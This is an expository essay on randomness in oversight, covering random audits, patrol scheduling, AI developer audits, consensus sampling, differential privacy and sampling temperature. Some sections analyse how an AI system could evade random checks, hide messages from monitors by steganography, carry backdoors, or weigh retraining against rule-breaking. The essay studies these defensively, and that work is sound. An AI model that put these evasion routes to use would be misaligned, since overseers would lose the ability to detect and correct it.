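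Avis and colleagues found that corruption was about 8% lower in municipalities that had been audited before than in those going through their first audit. An earlier audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. In municipalities with local media, where mayors were most likely to hear about audits nearby, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%.

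The 8% measures the effect of past audits, not the benefit of drawing at random, because both groups had the same chance of coming up in the next draw. Mayors could work out the odds in any one lottery but didn't know how many lotteries there would be, and an audit in their own or a neighboring municipality probably made them expect more lotteries. In the model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences accounts for 72% of the reduction.

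In Puerto Rico, unlike in Brazil, politicians could anticipate the audits. Reports released there shortly before an election reduced corruption briefly, but the effect had disappeared by later rounds of audits. We would expect this if officials behaved well only when they knew that a report was coming. But the two places also differ in their courts, elections and audit agencies, so the comparison is weak evidence about randomness.

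A second Brazilian study measured the effect of raising the odds of an audit. In May 2009 the audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, estimate that this raised the annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption by about 15 points. They found no effect on the quality of basic health care or on whether cash transfers went to eligible families.

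This is the best evidence here that a lottery can deter people who will probably not be drawn. Only 30 of the 120 municipalities would be audited that year, and none knew in advance whether it would be one of them. But the comparison group faced a lower risk of an audit, so the study did not test random selection against an announced list of the same length. The inspection game implies that if the agency had named the 30 in advance, the other 90 would have had no new reason to behave. Measuring the size of that difference in practice would take another experiment.

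### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles airport have used software called ARMOR since August 2007 to decide where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and where to send dog patrols. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that the police had previously alternated between checkpoints, a pattern an observer could learn to predict. ARMOR calculates a mixed strategy against several possible types of attacker and draws a schedule from it at random. Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint at a given time, and the software warns them if they forbid a very likely checkpoint or require a very unlikely one.

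In the team's calculations, three dog patrols on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six that went to each terminal with equal probability. On one Friday, the average payoff to the police was 1.37 with ARMOR's three patrols and −1.47 with the other six. This supports giving valuable targets a higher chance of a patrol. But both schedules were random, so the comparison doesn't show whether random patrols work better than predictable ones. The scores also come from the same model of attackers that ARMOR uses to choose its schedule. If the model is wrong about what attackers want, the scores are wrong too.

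The evidence from the airport is weaker. The police liked the system, and officers made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring in weapons by car. But any checkpoint might have led to some arrests, and there was no similar airport with predictable checkpoints for comparison. Deterrence is even harder to observe, because it consists of attacks that don't take place. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) warns that the usual evidence in computer science, such as running times and proofs that a strategy is optimal, may be largely irrelevant to whether a system like this reduces risk.

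Trains allow better experiments because fare dodging is common enough to measure. *Game-Theoretic Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* reports one of the first controlled field tests of game-theoretic patrol schedules, on the Los Angeles Metro. In related trials, a calculated schedule did better than a random one that officers adjusted based on their knowledge of the day's conditions. Another trial sent 80 officers to patrol ten metro stations for eight hours and found that the software provided a better security presence than human planners did. These trials compare ways of scheduling patrols, often with randomness in both schedules, and one day's results don't show whether regular offenders would learn a fixed timetable.

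### Audits of AI developers

Illinois has chosen audits on a known schedule. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that earlier laws in California and New York don't require this. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must also publish a framework covering their cybersecurity, their internal use of their own models, and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

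Unlike most Brazilian mayors, developers covered by the law can't hope to avoid an audit, because an auditor comes every year. The fixed date matters only for conduct that a developer can correct or conceal beforehand. Suppose a company has promised to run a safety test before each of 400 model updates in a year, and each test leaves a record that nobody can alter later. After the year ends, the auditor draws 40 updates at random and asks for their test records. If the company skipped 20 tests, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one untested update, even though the company knew the audit date in advance.

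Other promises leave no such record. A company might let too many employees copy a model's files for eleven months, then tighten the rules in December, just before an annual visit, and the auditor would find everything in order. To check such a promise, the auditor would need access on days the company can't predict, or an automatic log of who opened the files.

Random selection also gives no protection if a company can make the cases the auditor sees differ from the rest. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it, so testing more cars in the same laboratory wouldn't have exposed the cheating. An AI developer could similarly show an auditor a more cautious version of a model than the one its own engineers use.

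The penalty may be the weakest part of the Illinois law. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If skipping a safety measure saves a company $10 million, a first fine leaves it at least $9 million ahead. No audit rate, random or not, can deter a company that comes out ahead after being caught. Bad publicity, lost customers and lawsuits could make a violation cost much more than the fine, depending on how much the public and customers learn of the auditor's findings.

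Inspections under an agreement between governments would face the single-violation problem. Suppose several countries agreed to limit the training of powerful models and declared 200 data centres between them, and inspectors visited 20 of these at random each year. A country that broke the agreement at one declared site would have a 10% chance of a visit there that year. Undeclared sites would never be selected, so inspectors would need another way to find them, such as records of chip sales or electricity use. And if a government expected a decisive military advantage from breaking the agreement, few penalties would be large enough for a 10% chance of inspection to deter it.

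### Checks on AI systems themselves

Developers with limited capacity for trusted review of an AI system's actions can use part of it on a random sample. The detection formula then applies whatever the system's goals are, provided the system can't predict which actions will be checked or distinguish them from unchecked ones.

Deterrence is less certain to carry over to AI systems. A mayor fears prison and a company fears losing money, but a fine on the developer is no loss to the system. An audit can deter the system only if it expects a consequence it wants to avoid, such as retraining or removal from service, and weighs that against what it gains by breaking a rule. The threat of an audit won't change what the system does if it breaks the rule by mistake or expects to get what it wants before anyone reads the sample.

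## Which guarantees no deterministic system can give

The definitions of some guarantees exclude nearly every deterministic system, however much thought goes into designing it. These guarantees are counterexamples to Jaynes's belief that enough careful thought can replace any random draw. Randomness is unnecessary in some other settings, such as an audit where the auditor can check every case.

### Limits on probability ratios

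A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution D. A deterministic rule takes a single action a with probability 1, so to meet the same bound it needs

1 ≤ D(a)/q

which means D(a) ≥ q. The rule can therefore give the guarantee only by choosing an action that already has a probability of at least q under the base distribution.

A trusted model sometimes gives one action a high probability. For example, it may answer "Paris" 95% of the time when asked for the capital of France. A rule that always answers "Paris" makes that answer only about 1.05 times as likely. But when asked for a 300-word story, the model may give each possible story a probability of at most 10^-100. A rule that always tells the same story then makes that story at least 10^100 times as likely.

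The same reasoning gives a minimum number of different outputs that a system must be able to produce. Let T be the set of all outputs it might give. The system's probability of T is 1, so T must have a probability of at least q under the base distribution. If q is 0.01 and no single output has more than a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution, T must contain at least 10,000 outputs.

More thought doesn't help, because the bound depends only on probabilities and not on how good the output is.

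### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a bound of this kind to combine several models when nobody knows which of them to trust. It addresses harms that people can't see in the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography) or a security flaw planted in a long program. Cryptographers have proved that some hidden messages are undetectable from the output alone. But a model that hides a credit card number in a picture of a horse gives that exact picture a much higher probability than honest models do.

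The method uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to write that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with this probability.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

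Suppose k = 3, s = 2 and the three probabilities are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5. The two smallest average 0.01, and all three average about 0.173. The method accepts the answer with probability 0.01/0.173, or about 0.06. If all three probabilities had been 0.01, it would have accepted the answer with probability 1.

In one round, the method draws this answer with probability 0.173 and then accepts it with probability 0.01/0.173, so it returns the answer with probability 0.01. By the same cancellation, the chance of returning any given answer in a round is the average of its s smallest probabilities. That average can't exceed the answer's average probability over the s safe models, whichever ones they are. Summing this bound over all unsafe answers and at most R rounds gives the main theorem, that the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

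If two safe models each give an unsafe answer once in a million responses and R is 10, the combined system does so at most once in 100,000, even if the third model is malicious. The theorem holds for every set of unsafe answers, so nobody has to define "unsafe" first.

Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information a malicious model can send through the system. They prove that the method behaves as if the safe models had written R answers and the other models could influence only which one it returns, or whether it abstains. That choice among R + 1 options can carry at most log2(R + 1) bits. With R = 3, this is 2 bits per answer, while a 20-digit card number takes 67. The limit applies to each answer separately, so leaks can add up over repeated requests.

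### Why a fixed consensus rule fails

A deterministic alternative could return the answer on which the models agree most, for example the one whose two smallest probabilities have the highest average. Suppose two safe models choose evenly among the same 1,024 answers, and a malicious third model puts all its probability on one of them. The two smallest probabilities for that answer are both 1/1,024. The malicious model gives every other answer a probability of zero, so the average for each of those is half as large. The rule therefore always returns the malicious model's choice, which can encode a 10-bit message. Consensus sampling with R = 3 returns that answer with probability at most 3/1,024.

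Another deterministic rule could ignore the models' probabilities and always return the first answer on the list. This would leak nothing, but if the first answer contained a security flaw, every user would get that answer, even though each safe model would have given it only once in 1,024 times. So chance is necessary here because one of the models may be adversarial and because the theorem has to hold for every possible set of unsafe answers.

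A deterministic system that always abstains satisfies the theorem, even with R = 0, because abstaining counts as safe. A deterministic system that answers can also satisfy it when the models strongly agree. For example, if all three models answer "no" to a question at least 90% of the time, always answering "no" increases the risk by a factor of at most 1.11.

### When safe models disagree

Let Z be the average of the s smallest probabilities, added up over all possible answers. This is the chance that a round produces an answer, so the method abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Two safe models overlap by 0.2 if the smaller of their two probabilities, added up over all answers, comes to 0.2. With three models, this guarantees that Z is at least 0.1. For Z = 0.1:

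| Rounds (R) | Chance of abstaining | Largest possible increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 times |
| 10 | 35% | 6.5 times |
| 44 | 1% | 9.9 times |

The last column never exceeds 1/Z, which is 10 here. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can guarantee a factor below 1/Z.

However, Z can be tiny for long answers. Suppose two safe models would write the same essay, except that one always writes "colour" and the other always writes "color". The two models then have no overlap, and a malicious third model can force the system to abstain every time by giving both essays a probability of zero. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained in the same way overlapped very little. They suggest using the method for short, tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas, or having large models pass hints to a small trusted model that writes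 the answer.

They also expect the method to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, but a single jailbreak often works on many models at once.

Two experiments tested consensus sampling in settings that avoid the overlap problem. In the first, a model hid messages of 1 to 16 bits in 64-bit strings. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones, because the safe models were much less likely to produce a long message by chance than a short one. The second used the open image model Janus-Pro-7B with 30 prompts. Two sources drew ordinary pictures, and a third hid a card number in each picture. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third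 of the time, while consensus sampling returned none in the 30 cases.

Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third put all its probability on its own picture. Each round should therefore have succeeded half the time:

| Rounds (R) | Abstentions predicted | Abstentions observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 6% | 0% |

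With only 30 prompts, these differences could be due to chance. The experiment confirms that the method works as the theory predicts, but independently trained models would abstain far more often.

### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always answers. It keeps every rejected answer and, after R rejections, shortlists up to s answers that came closest to acceptance. With three models and s = 2, it then returns the shortlisted answer that received the highest probability from any single model.

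This adds a term to the risk bound, (1 − Z)^R × ρ, where ρ is the chance that the final pick is unsafe. The paper treats the term as negligible for large R, but this is true only if Z isn't tiny. With Z = 0.001 and R = 10, the system reaches the final pick 99% of the time.

The term can also matter when the safe models agree perfectly. In the example with 1,024 answers and R = 3, all three rounds fail about 12.5% of the time. If the malicious model wrote at least two of the three rejected answers, its choice gets onto the shortlist and wins. Overall, the system returns the malicious model's choice about 9% of the time, compared with at most 0.3% for the original method. Raising R to 10 reduces the use of the final pick to about one request in 1,000.

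The paper compared the methods using probabilities from small language models and simulated unsafe models. Its "safe rate" is the share of requests for which a safe model wrote the final answer, so an abstention lowers it. Subtracting both the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share of requests answered by an unsafe model:

| Unsafe models | Method | Safe model answered | Abstained | Unsafe model answered |
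|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Original | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| A minority | Reliable | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Colluding | Original | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Colluding | Reliable | 68% | 0% | 32% |

The new method is much more useful, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But it gives users about twice as many answers from unsafe models. Not all of those answers are harmful, but someone who would rather have no answer than a sabotaged one should prefer the original method.

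### Why privacy requires noise

Differential privacy limits what the published results of a data analysis can reveal about any one person. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, illustrate the danger with two questions about a medical database. The first asks how many people have the sickle cell trait, and the second asks how many people not named X have it. Each answer covers a large group, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether Mr. X has it.

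Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives the formal definition. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A system M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set T of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T]

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.105. This is another bound on a ratio of probabilities, but here the reference distribution is that of the system's own outputs on a dataset that differs in one person's record.

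Suppose M is deterministic and outputs a on dataset x. If T contains only a, the left side is 1, so the probability that M outputs a on x′ can't be zero. Since M is deterministic, it must output a on x′ too. We can turn any dataset into any other of the same size by changing one record at a time, and no step changes the output. A deterministic private system therefore gives the same output on every dataset of a given size. Brenner and Nissim, in *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms*, call this an immediate consequence of the definition.

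A common relaxation adds a small number δ to the right side of the inequality. The proof still works for any δ below 1, because two neighbours with different outputs would require 1 ≤ 0 + δ.

Rounding is deterministic and hides any one person in most datasets, but it does not provide differential privacy, which has to hold in all of them. Suppose a hospital rounds every count to the nearest 10, with 5s rounded up. An observer who knows that 14 of the other patients have a disease can work out whether the last one does, because the published count is 10 if that patient is healthy and 20 if not.

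*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) shows how coarse data can also fail to protect privacy when an observer combines two sources. In its example, a state and a company each publish credit scores with only rough ages and postal codes. Marcia is in both datasets, and four people in each match her description. Only the score 613 appears in both groups, so it must be hers.

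Randomization is needed here because an observer may know everything except one person's record. A hospital that was sure nobody knew that much could publish rounded counts, but it would be relying on the observer's ignorance, just as the left-to-right player in Find the Lady relies on the dealer's.

### How noise protects people and how much it takes

The simplest private method is randomized response, which Vadhan traces to surveys in the 1960s. Each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 75% and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Someone whose true answer is yes is then only three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no. The researcher can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If 40% of people say yes, the true share is about (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5, or 30%.

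If a trusted organization holds the data, it can add noise to the total count instead. One person changes the count by at most 1, so the organization needs noise whose probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε from each whole number to the next. With ε = 0.1, such noise shifts the count by more than 30 in either direction only about 5% of the time. An error of 30 is small in a count of 100,000 people but makes a count of 20 useless.

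Canonne, Su and Vadhan (2024), in *The Randomness Complexity of Differential Privacy*, cite an estimate that the 2020 US census needed at least 90 terabytes of random bits, and ask how few would be enough. A single reasonably accurate count needs about one random bit when ε is small. The usual methods add separate noise to each of d counts, so the number of bits grows in proportion to d. Canonne and colleagues prove that log2 d bits plus a constant are enough on average, which is 10 plus a constant for 1,024 counts. They also prove that any method with useful accuracy needs at least log2 d bits minus a constant when ε is at most 1/d and the other privacy and error limits are also strict.

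Ghentiyala (2025), in *Efficient derandomization of differentially private counting queries*, explains how such savings are possible and gives a fast method. Suppose there are 1,000 counts, and the noise for each is always smaller than 20. The system draws one random shift, adds it to every count and rounds the results down to multiples of 2,000. It then has to draw separate noise only for the counts close enough to a rounding boundary that noise could change the result, which is about 20 of the 1,000. However, the rounding can make each published number wrong by about 2,000.

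*Overcoming the Randomness-Utility Trade-off in Answering Differentially Private Linear Queries* (Ghentiyala, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) proves that using fewer random bits doesn't have to reduce accuracy, which had been unclear for two years. Its method achieves the best possible error, up to a constant factor, with a number of random bits proportional to log d. The method is too slow to use in practice, and the paper's fast version has errors larger by a factor of about log d.

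Some of the random bits can be public. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) separates these from the private bits that protect people, and proves a lower limit on the number of private bits. If an observer could see every bit, the system would be deterministic to that observer, so by the earlier proof it could protect privacy only by ignoring its data.

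### Limits on average cost

Randomization can also be necessary when there is no opponent or observer. Suppose an agent can take one action with a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, or another with no reward and no cost. Its owner requires an expected cost of at most 1 on every run. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, the expected cost is 2p, so p can be at most 1/2. The expected reward is 10p, so the best policy is to flip a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. The only deterministic policy within the limit always takes the second action and earns nothing.

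The averaging argument doesn't apply because the owner hasn't put reward and cost on a single scale. If the owner instead subtracted λ from the reward for each unit of cost, the first action would be worth 10 − 2λ. The agent should then always take it if λ is below 5 and never if λ is above 5. Tossing a coin would never do better than the best single action.

The coin is the best policy only because of how the owner worded the limit:

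| Limit on cost | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of each run at most 1 | Toss a fair coin | 5 |
| Actual cost of each run at most 1 | Always take the second action | 0 |
| At most a 10% chance that a run costs more than 1 | Take the first action with probability 10% | 1 |
| Average cost over every two runs at most 1 | Alternate between the actions | 5 |

A limit on the actual cost of each run rules out some actions, and the averaging argument applies to those that remain. Alternating earns as much on average as flipping the coin and controls the total cost better. Over 100 runs, alternating costs exactly 100, while the coin's total typically varies by about 10 in either direction. But if an opponent can choose which runs to interfere with, predictable alternation may be dangerous, and randomizing becomes useful again for the same reason as in the guard example.

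A limit on average cost that is met by tossing a coin is worth having only if low-cost runs can make up for high-cost ones. If the cost is fuel or money, they can, and a run that costs 2 and a run that costs nothing average 1. But if a cost above 1 means that a robot injures someone, the coin toss leads to an injury in half of all runs, and the owner should have limited the cost of each run instead.

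A limit on expected cost can also make rare disasters attractive. Suppose the agent discovers a third action with a reward of 10,000 and a cost of 1,000. If it takes this action with probability 0.001 and otherwise does nothing, its expected cost is exactly 1 and its expected reward is 10, twice the expected reward of using the coin. To prevent this, the owner must also cap the cost of each run.

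A random policy is also harder to check. One recorded instance proves a violation if the agent must never take the first action, but not if it may take that action half the time. An inspector would need about 265 runs to tell an agent that takes the action 50% of the time from one that takes it 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way.

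## Does a lower sampling temperature make a language model safer?

The owner of an agent that tosses a fair coin chooses its odds, but a developer has less control over the odds of a language model's answers. Training determines which answers are more likely, and the developer can then change the sampling temperature to adjust how evenly probability is spread among them. A lower temperature makes unlikely answers rarer, so it looks like an easy way to prevent rare harmful ones.

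### How temperature changes the odds

Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The server divides the scores by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities with a formula known as softmax. If s_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ e^(s_j/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

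Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a harmful request, refusing, with a score of 4, and complying, with a score of 0. At temperature T, the chance of complying is p = 1/(1 + e^(4/T)). The last column of the table uses the repeated-tries formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to give the chance that the model complies at least once in 100 independent tries.

| Temperature | Complies on one try | Complies at least once in 100 tries |
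|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 0 | Never | Never |

Lowering the temperature makes the higher-scoring reply more likely, whether or not it is safe. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds that the model complies, from about 1 in 55 to 1 in 3,000. But if we swap the two scores, the model complies 98.2% of the time at temperature 1, 99.97% of the time at 0.5 and every time at zero.

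A model that usually refuses a harmful request at temperature 1 can comply with it at temperature zero. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model starts its reply with "Sure" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 30% of the time and "I" 30% of the time, and that it complies after "Sure" and refuses after the other two. It then refuses 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it refuses 53% of the time, and at zero it never refuses, because the refusals are split between two openings and "Sure" is the most likely first token.

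The average effect over many requests therefore depends on the mix of requests where refusing leads and requests where complying leads. If refusing leads by 4 on 990 of 1,000 harmful requests and complying leads by 1 on the other 10, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cuts the expected number of harmful replies from 25 to 10. If complying leads by 1 on 100 of the requests and refusing leads by 4 on the other 900, the same change raises the expected number from 89 to 100.

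### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how consistently four small open models refuse harmful requests: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model responded to 876 requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature, which gave 70,080 replies across the four models. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

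Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 runs. Within a single temperature, the average share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Larsen also checked how often a few runs of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label as the majority of all five:

| Temperature | One run agrees | Three runs agree |
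|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures measure repeatability, not safety. If a request gets four refusals and one harmful answer, its majority label is "refusal", and a single run that refuses counts as correct. At temperature zero the five runs are also nearly identical, so they would agree just as well on a request that the model always answers harmfully.

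Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, so the most stable setting did not produce the fewest harmful answers. Larsen warns that the rate may be this low because some high-temperature replies were too incoherent to count as help.

Some of the instability also came from the labelling model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature and sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. For Qwen 2.5, these inconsistencies account for at least 9 of the 81 requests whose label changed at temperature zero. Many other changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

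A second study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), measured failure rates directly by repeatedly giving models the same risky requests. It counted a reply as a failure if it was harmful, failed to refuse when it should have, or was gibberish. In a first test on one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, the failure rate rose slightly, from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main test, on 90 other requests, the rates for Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while the rate for GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose.

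That five-point fall must have come mostly from a decrease in gibberish, because at temperature zero 6.1% of GPT-OSS's replies were gibberish and only 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse. It therefore provides little evidence about harmful answers. Together, the two studies do not support a general rule that lower temperatures produce fewer harmful replies, although they cover only a few models, most of them small.

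### What five seeds can't reveal

In the two-reply example, the model complies 1.8% of the time at temperature 1. Five runs would all be refusals 91% of the time, so a tester would probably record the request as safe. Five refusals in a row are weak evidence in general, because they would still occur about 5% of the time if the true rate of harmful answers were 45%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same 95% confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

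More runs at temperature zero don't solve this, because they mostly repeat the same answer. Angell and colleagues tested other models in the same way as Llama-3.1-8B. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests and Phi-4 to 1.0%. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of the requests and Phi-4 to 27.1%. A test with one answer per request would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

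Deploying the model at temperature zero keeps these rare samples from users who send those exact requests, but users will phrase them differently. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to break the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Some rewordings may lead the model to give the harmful answer at temperature zero.

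Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for rare failures of this kind. They always took the top token, so the only randomness they considered was in the choice of prompt. The failures were extremely long replies and endless repetition, which waste computing power. Their method works as follows:

1. Build a set of prompts from random numbers and score the replies, for example by length.
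2. Keep the worst fraction, say a tenth.
3. Make small random changes to the survivors, accepting only those whose replies are still at least as bad as the cutoff.
4. Repeat with a stricter cutoff until enough replies reach the target.

If each of three rounds keeps a tenth of the prompts, and a fifth of the final prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues made such estimates with as few as 200 replies and found severe cases in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These probabilities apply only to their artificial prompts and don't measure how often real users would trigger the same behaviour.

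### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sufficiently rare output will almost certainly not appear in an ordinary sample. Researchers therefore try to learn from harmless replies.

Jones and colleagues do this by estimating each test query's probability of producing the harmful output, even if that output never appears during the test. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If we write the highest probability as 10^(−k), their model predicts that k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

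Suppose the riskiest query in a typical set of 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful output (k = 6), and the riskiest in a typical set of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (k = 4). A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk k by a third, and the forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have k = 2.67, or a 0.2% chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have k = 1.78, or 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

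Tests of the method on Claude models used queries that sought dangerous information. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, it underestimated the highest risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look ready for release.

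The forecasts are based on a trend across only ten queries, which an unusual test set can distort. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, an assumption that fails if people change their approach after seeing how the model responds.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) study the related question of how likely a model is to do something at least once in a very large number of attempts. They save computation by allocating more of their samples to the problems where success is rarer.

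A company with a released model can also test a new model on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the last reply, and having the new model write its own. In tests on about 1.3 million conversations, the company predicted how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten.

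This approach avoids the problem of artificial prompts, but OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handled a billion messages a day would produce 5,000 failures daily. For rarer failures, developers still need forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, or tests that deliberately search for them.

### Making the answers repeatable

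In Larsen's study at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text all five times for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. The texts probably differed because of rounding, which Thinking Machines found to vary with the server's batch size.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these rounding differences matter most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. This follows from the softmax formula. With two options at temperature 1, a small change ε in the gap between their scores changes either option's probability p by about p(1 − p)ε, which is 0.25ε at p = 0.5 but less than a tenth of that at p = 0.018. At temperature zero, the change affects which token is chosen only when the top scores are almost tied.

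Fixing the order of addition solves the problem but slows the server down. Thinking Machines' improved version took 42 seconds on a job that took the ordinary software 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a repeatable mode in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. A rival program, vLLM, also has such a mode, but its *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that users must switch on.

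The slowdown can be much larger on big models. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran models with 30 billion and 70 billion parameters on several processors at once, and found that the existing repeatable modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary software. People might still want repeatability because, in the same study, changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

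Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast code. A server has several small programs for each calculation and normally picks one according to how busy it is. These programs can round the same sum differently, so the result can depend on the load. The researchers work out which choices depend on the load and fix those in advance. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than the ordinary software.

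*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach and makes only some answers repeatable. The server first generates tokens the usual, fast way, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. This approach is useful on a shared server. In the repeatable mode of SGLang that the paper tested, one request that needed a repeatable answer also slowed down ten others and cut total output by 56%.

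Even a fixed batch size may not keep rounding consistent. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies servers that save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, so it can alter the rounding even when each request runs alone.

Repeatability no longer requires a low temperature. SGLang can use a seed to compute a random-looking number for each token, add it to the token's score, and choose the token with the highest total. It computes these numbers so that each token's chance of being chosen equals its softmax probability. With the same seed and the repeatable mode switched on, the same prompt gets the same answer at temperature 1 as reliably as at temperature 0. A company that wants to reproduce a harmful answer for an investigation can therefore record the seed and use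 any temperature.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Variation between samples is sometimes useful because it can reveal made-up answers. These may change each time someone asks the question, whereas a model that has learned a fact should answer consistently.

Suppose someone asks a model for the birth year of an obscure composer about whom it has no information. At temperature 1, it gives one year 30% of the time and seven others 10% of the time each. Five samples will all agree only 0.25% of the time, so a user who draws five will almost always see them differ, a warning that the answer is unreliable. At temperature 0.5, the most likely year's probability rises to 56%, and all five samples agree 5.6% of the time. At temperature zero they always agree, and the invented year looks as reliable as one the model learned in training.

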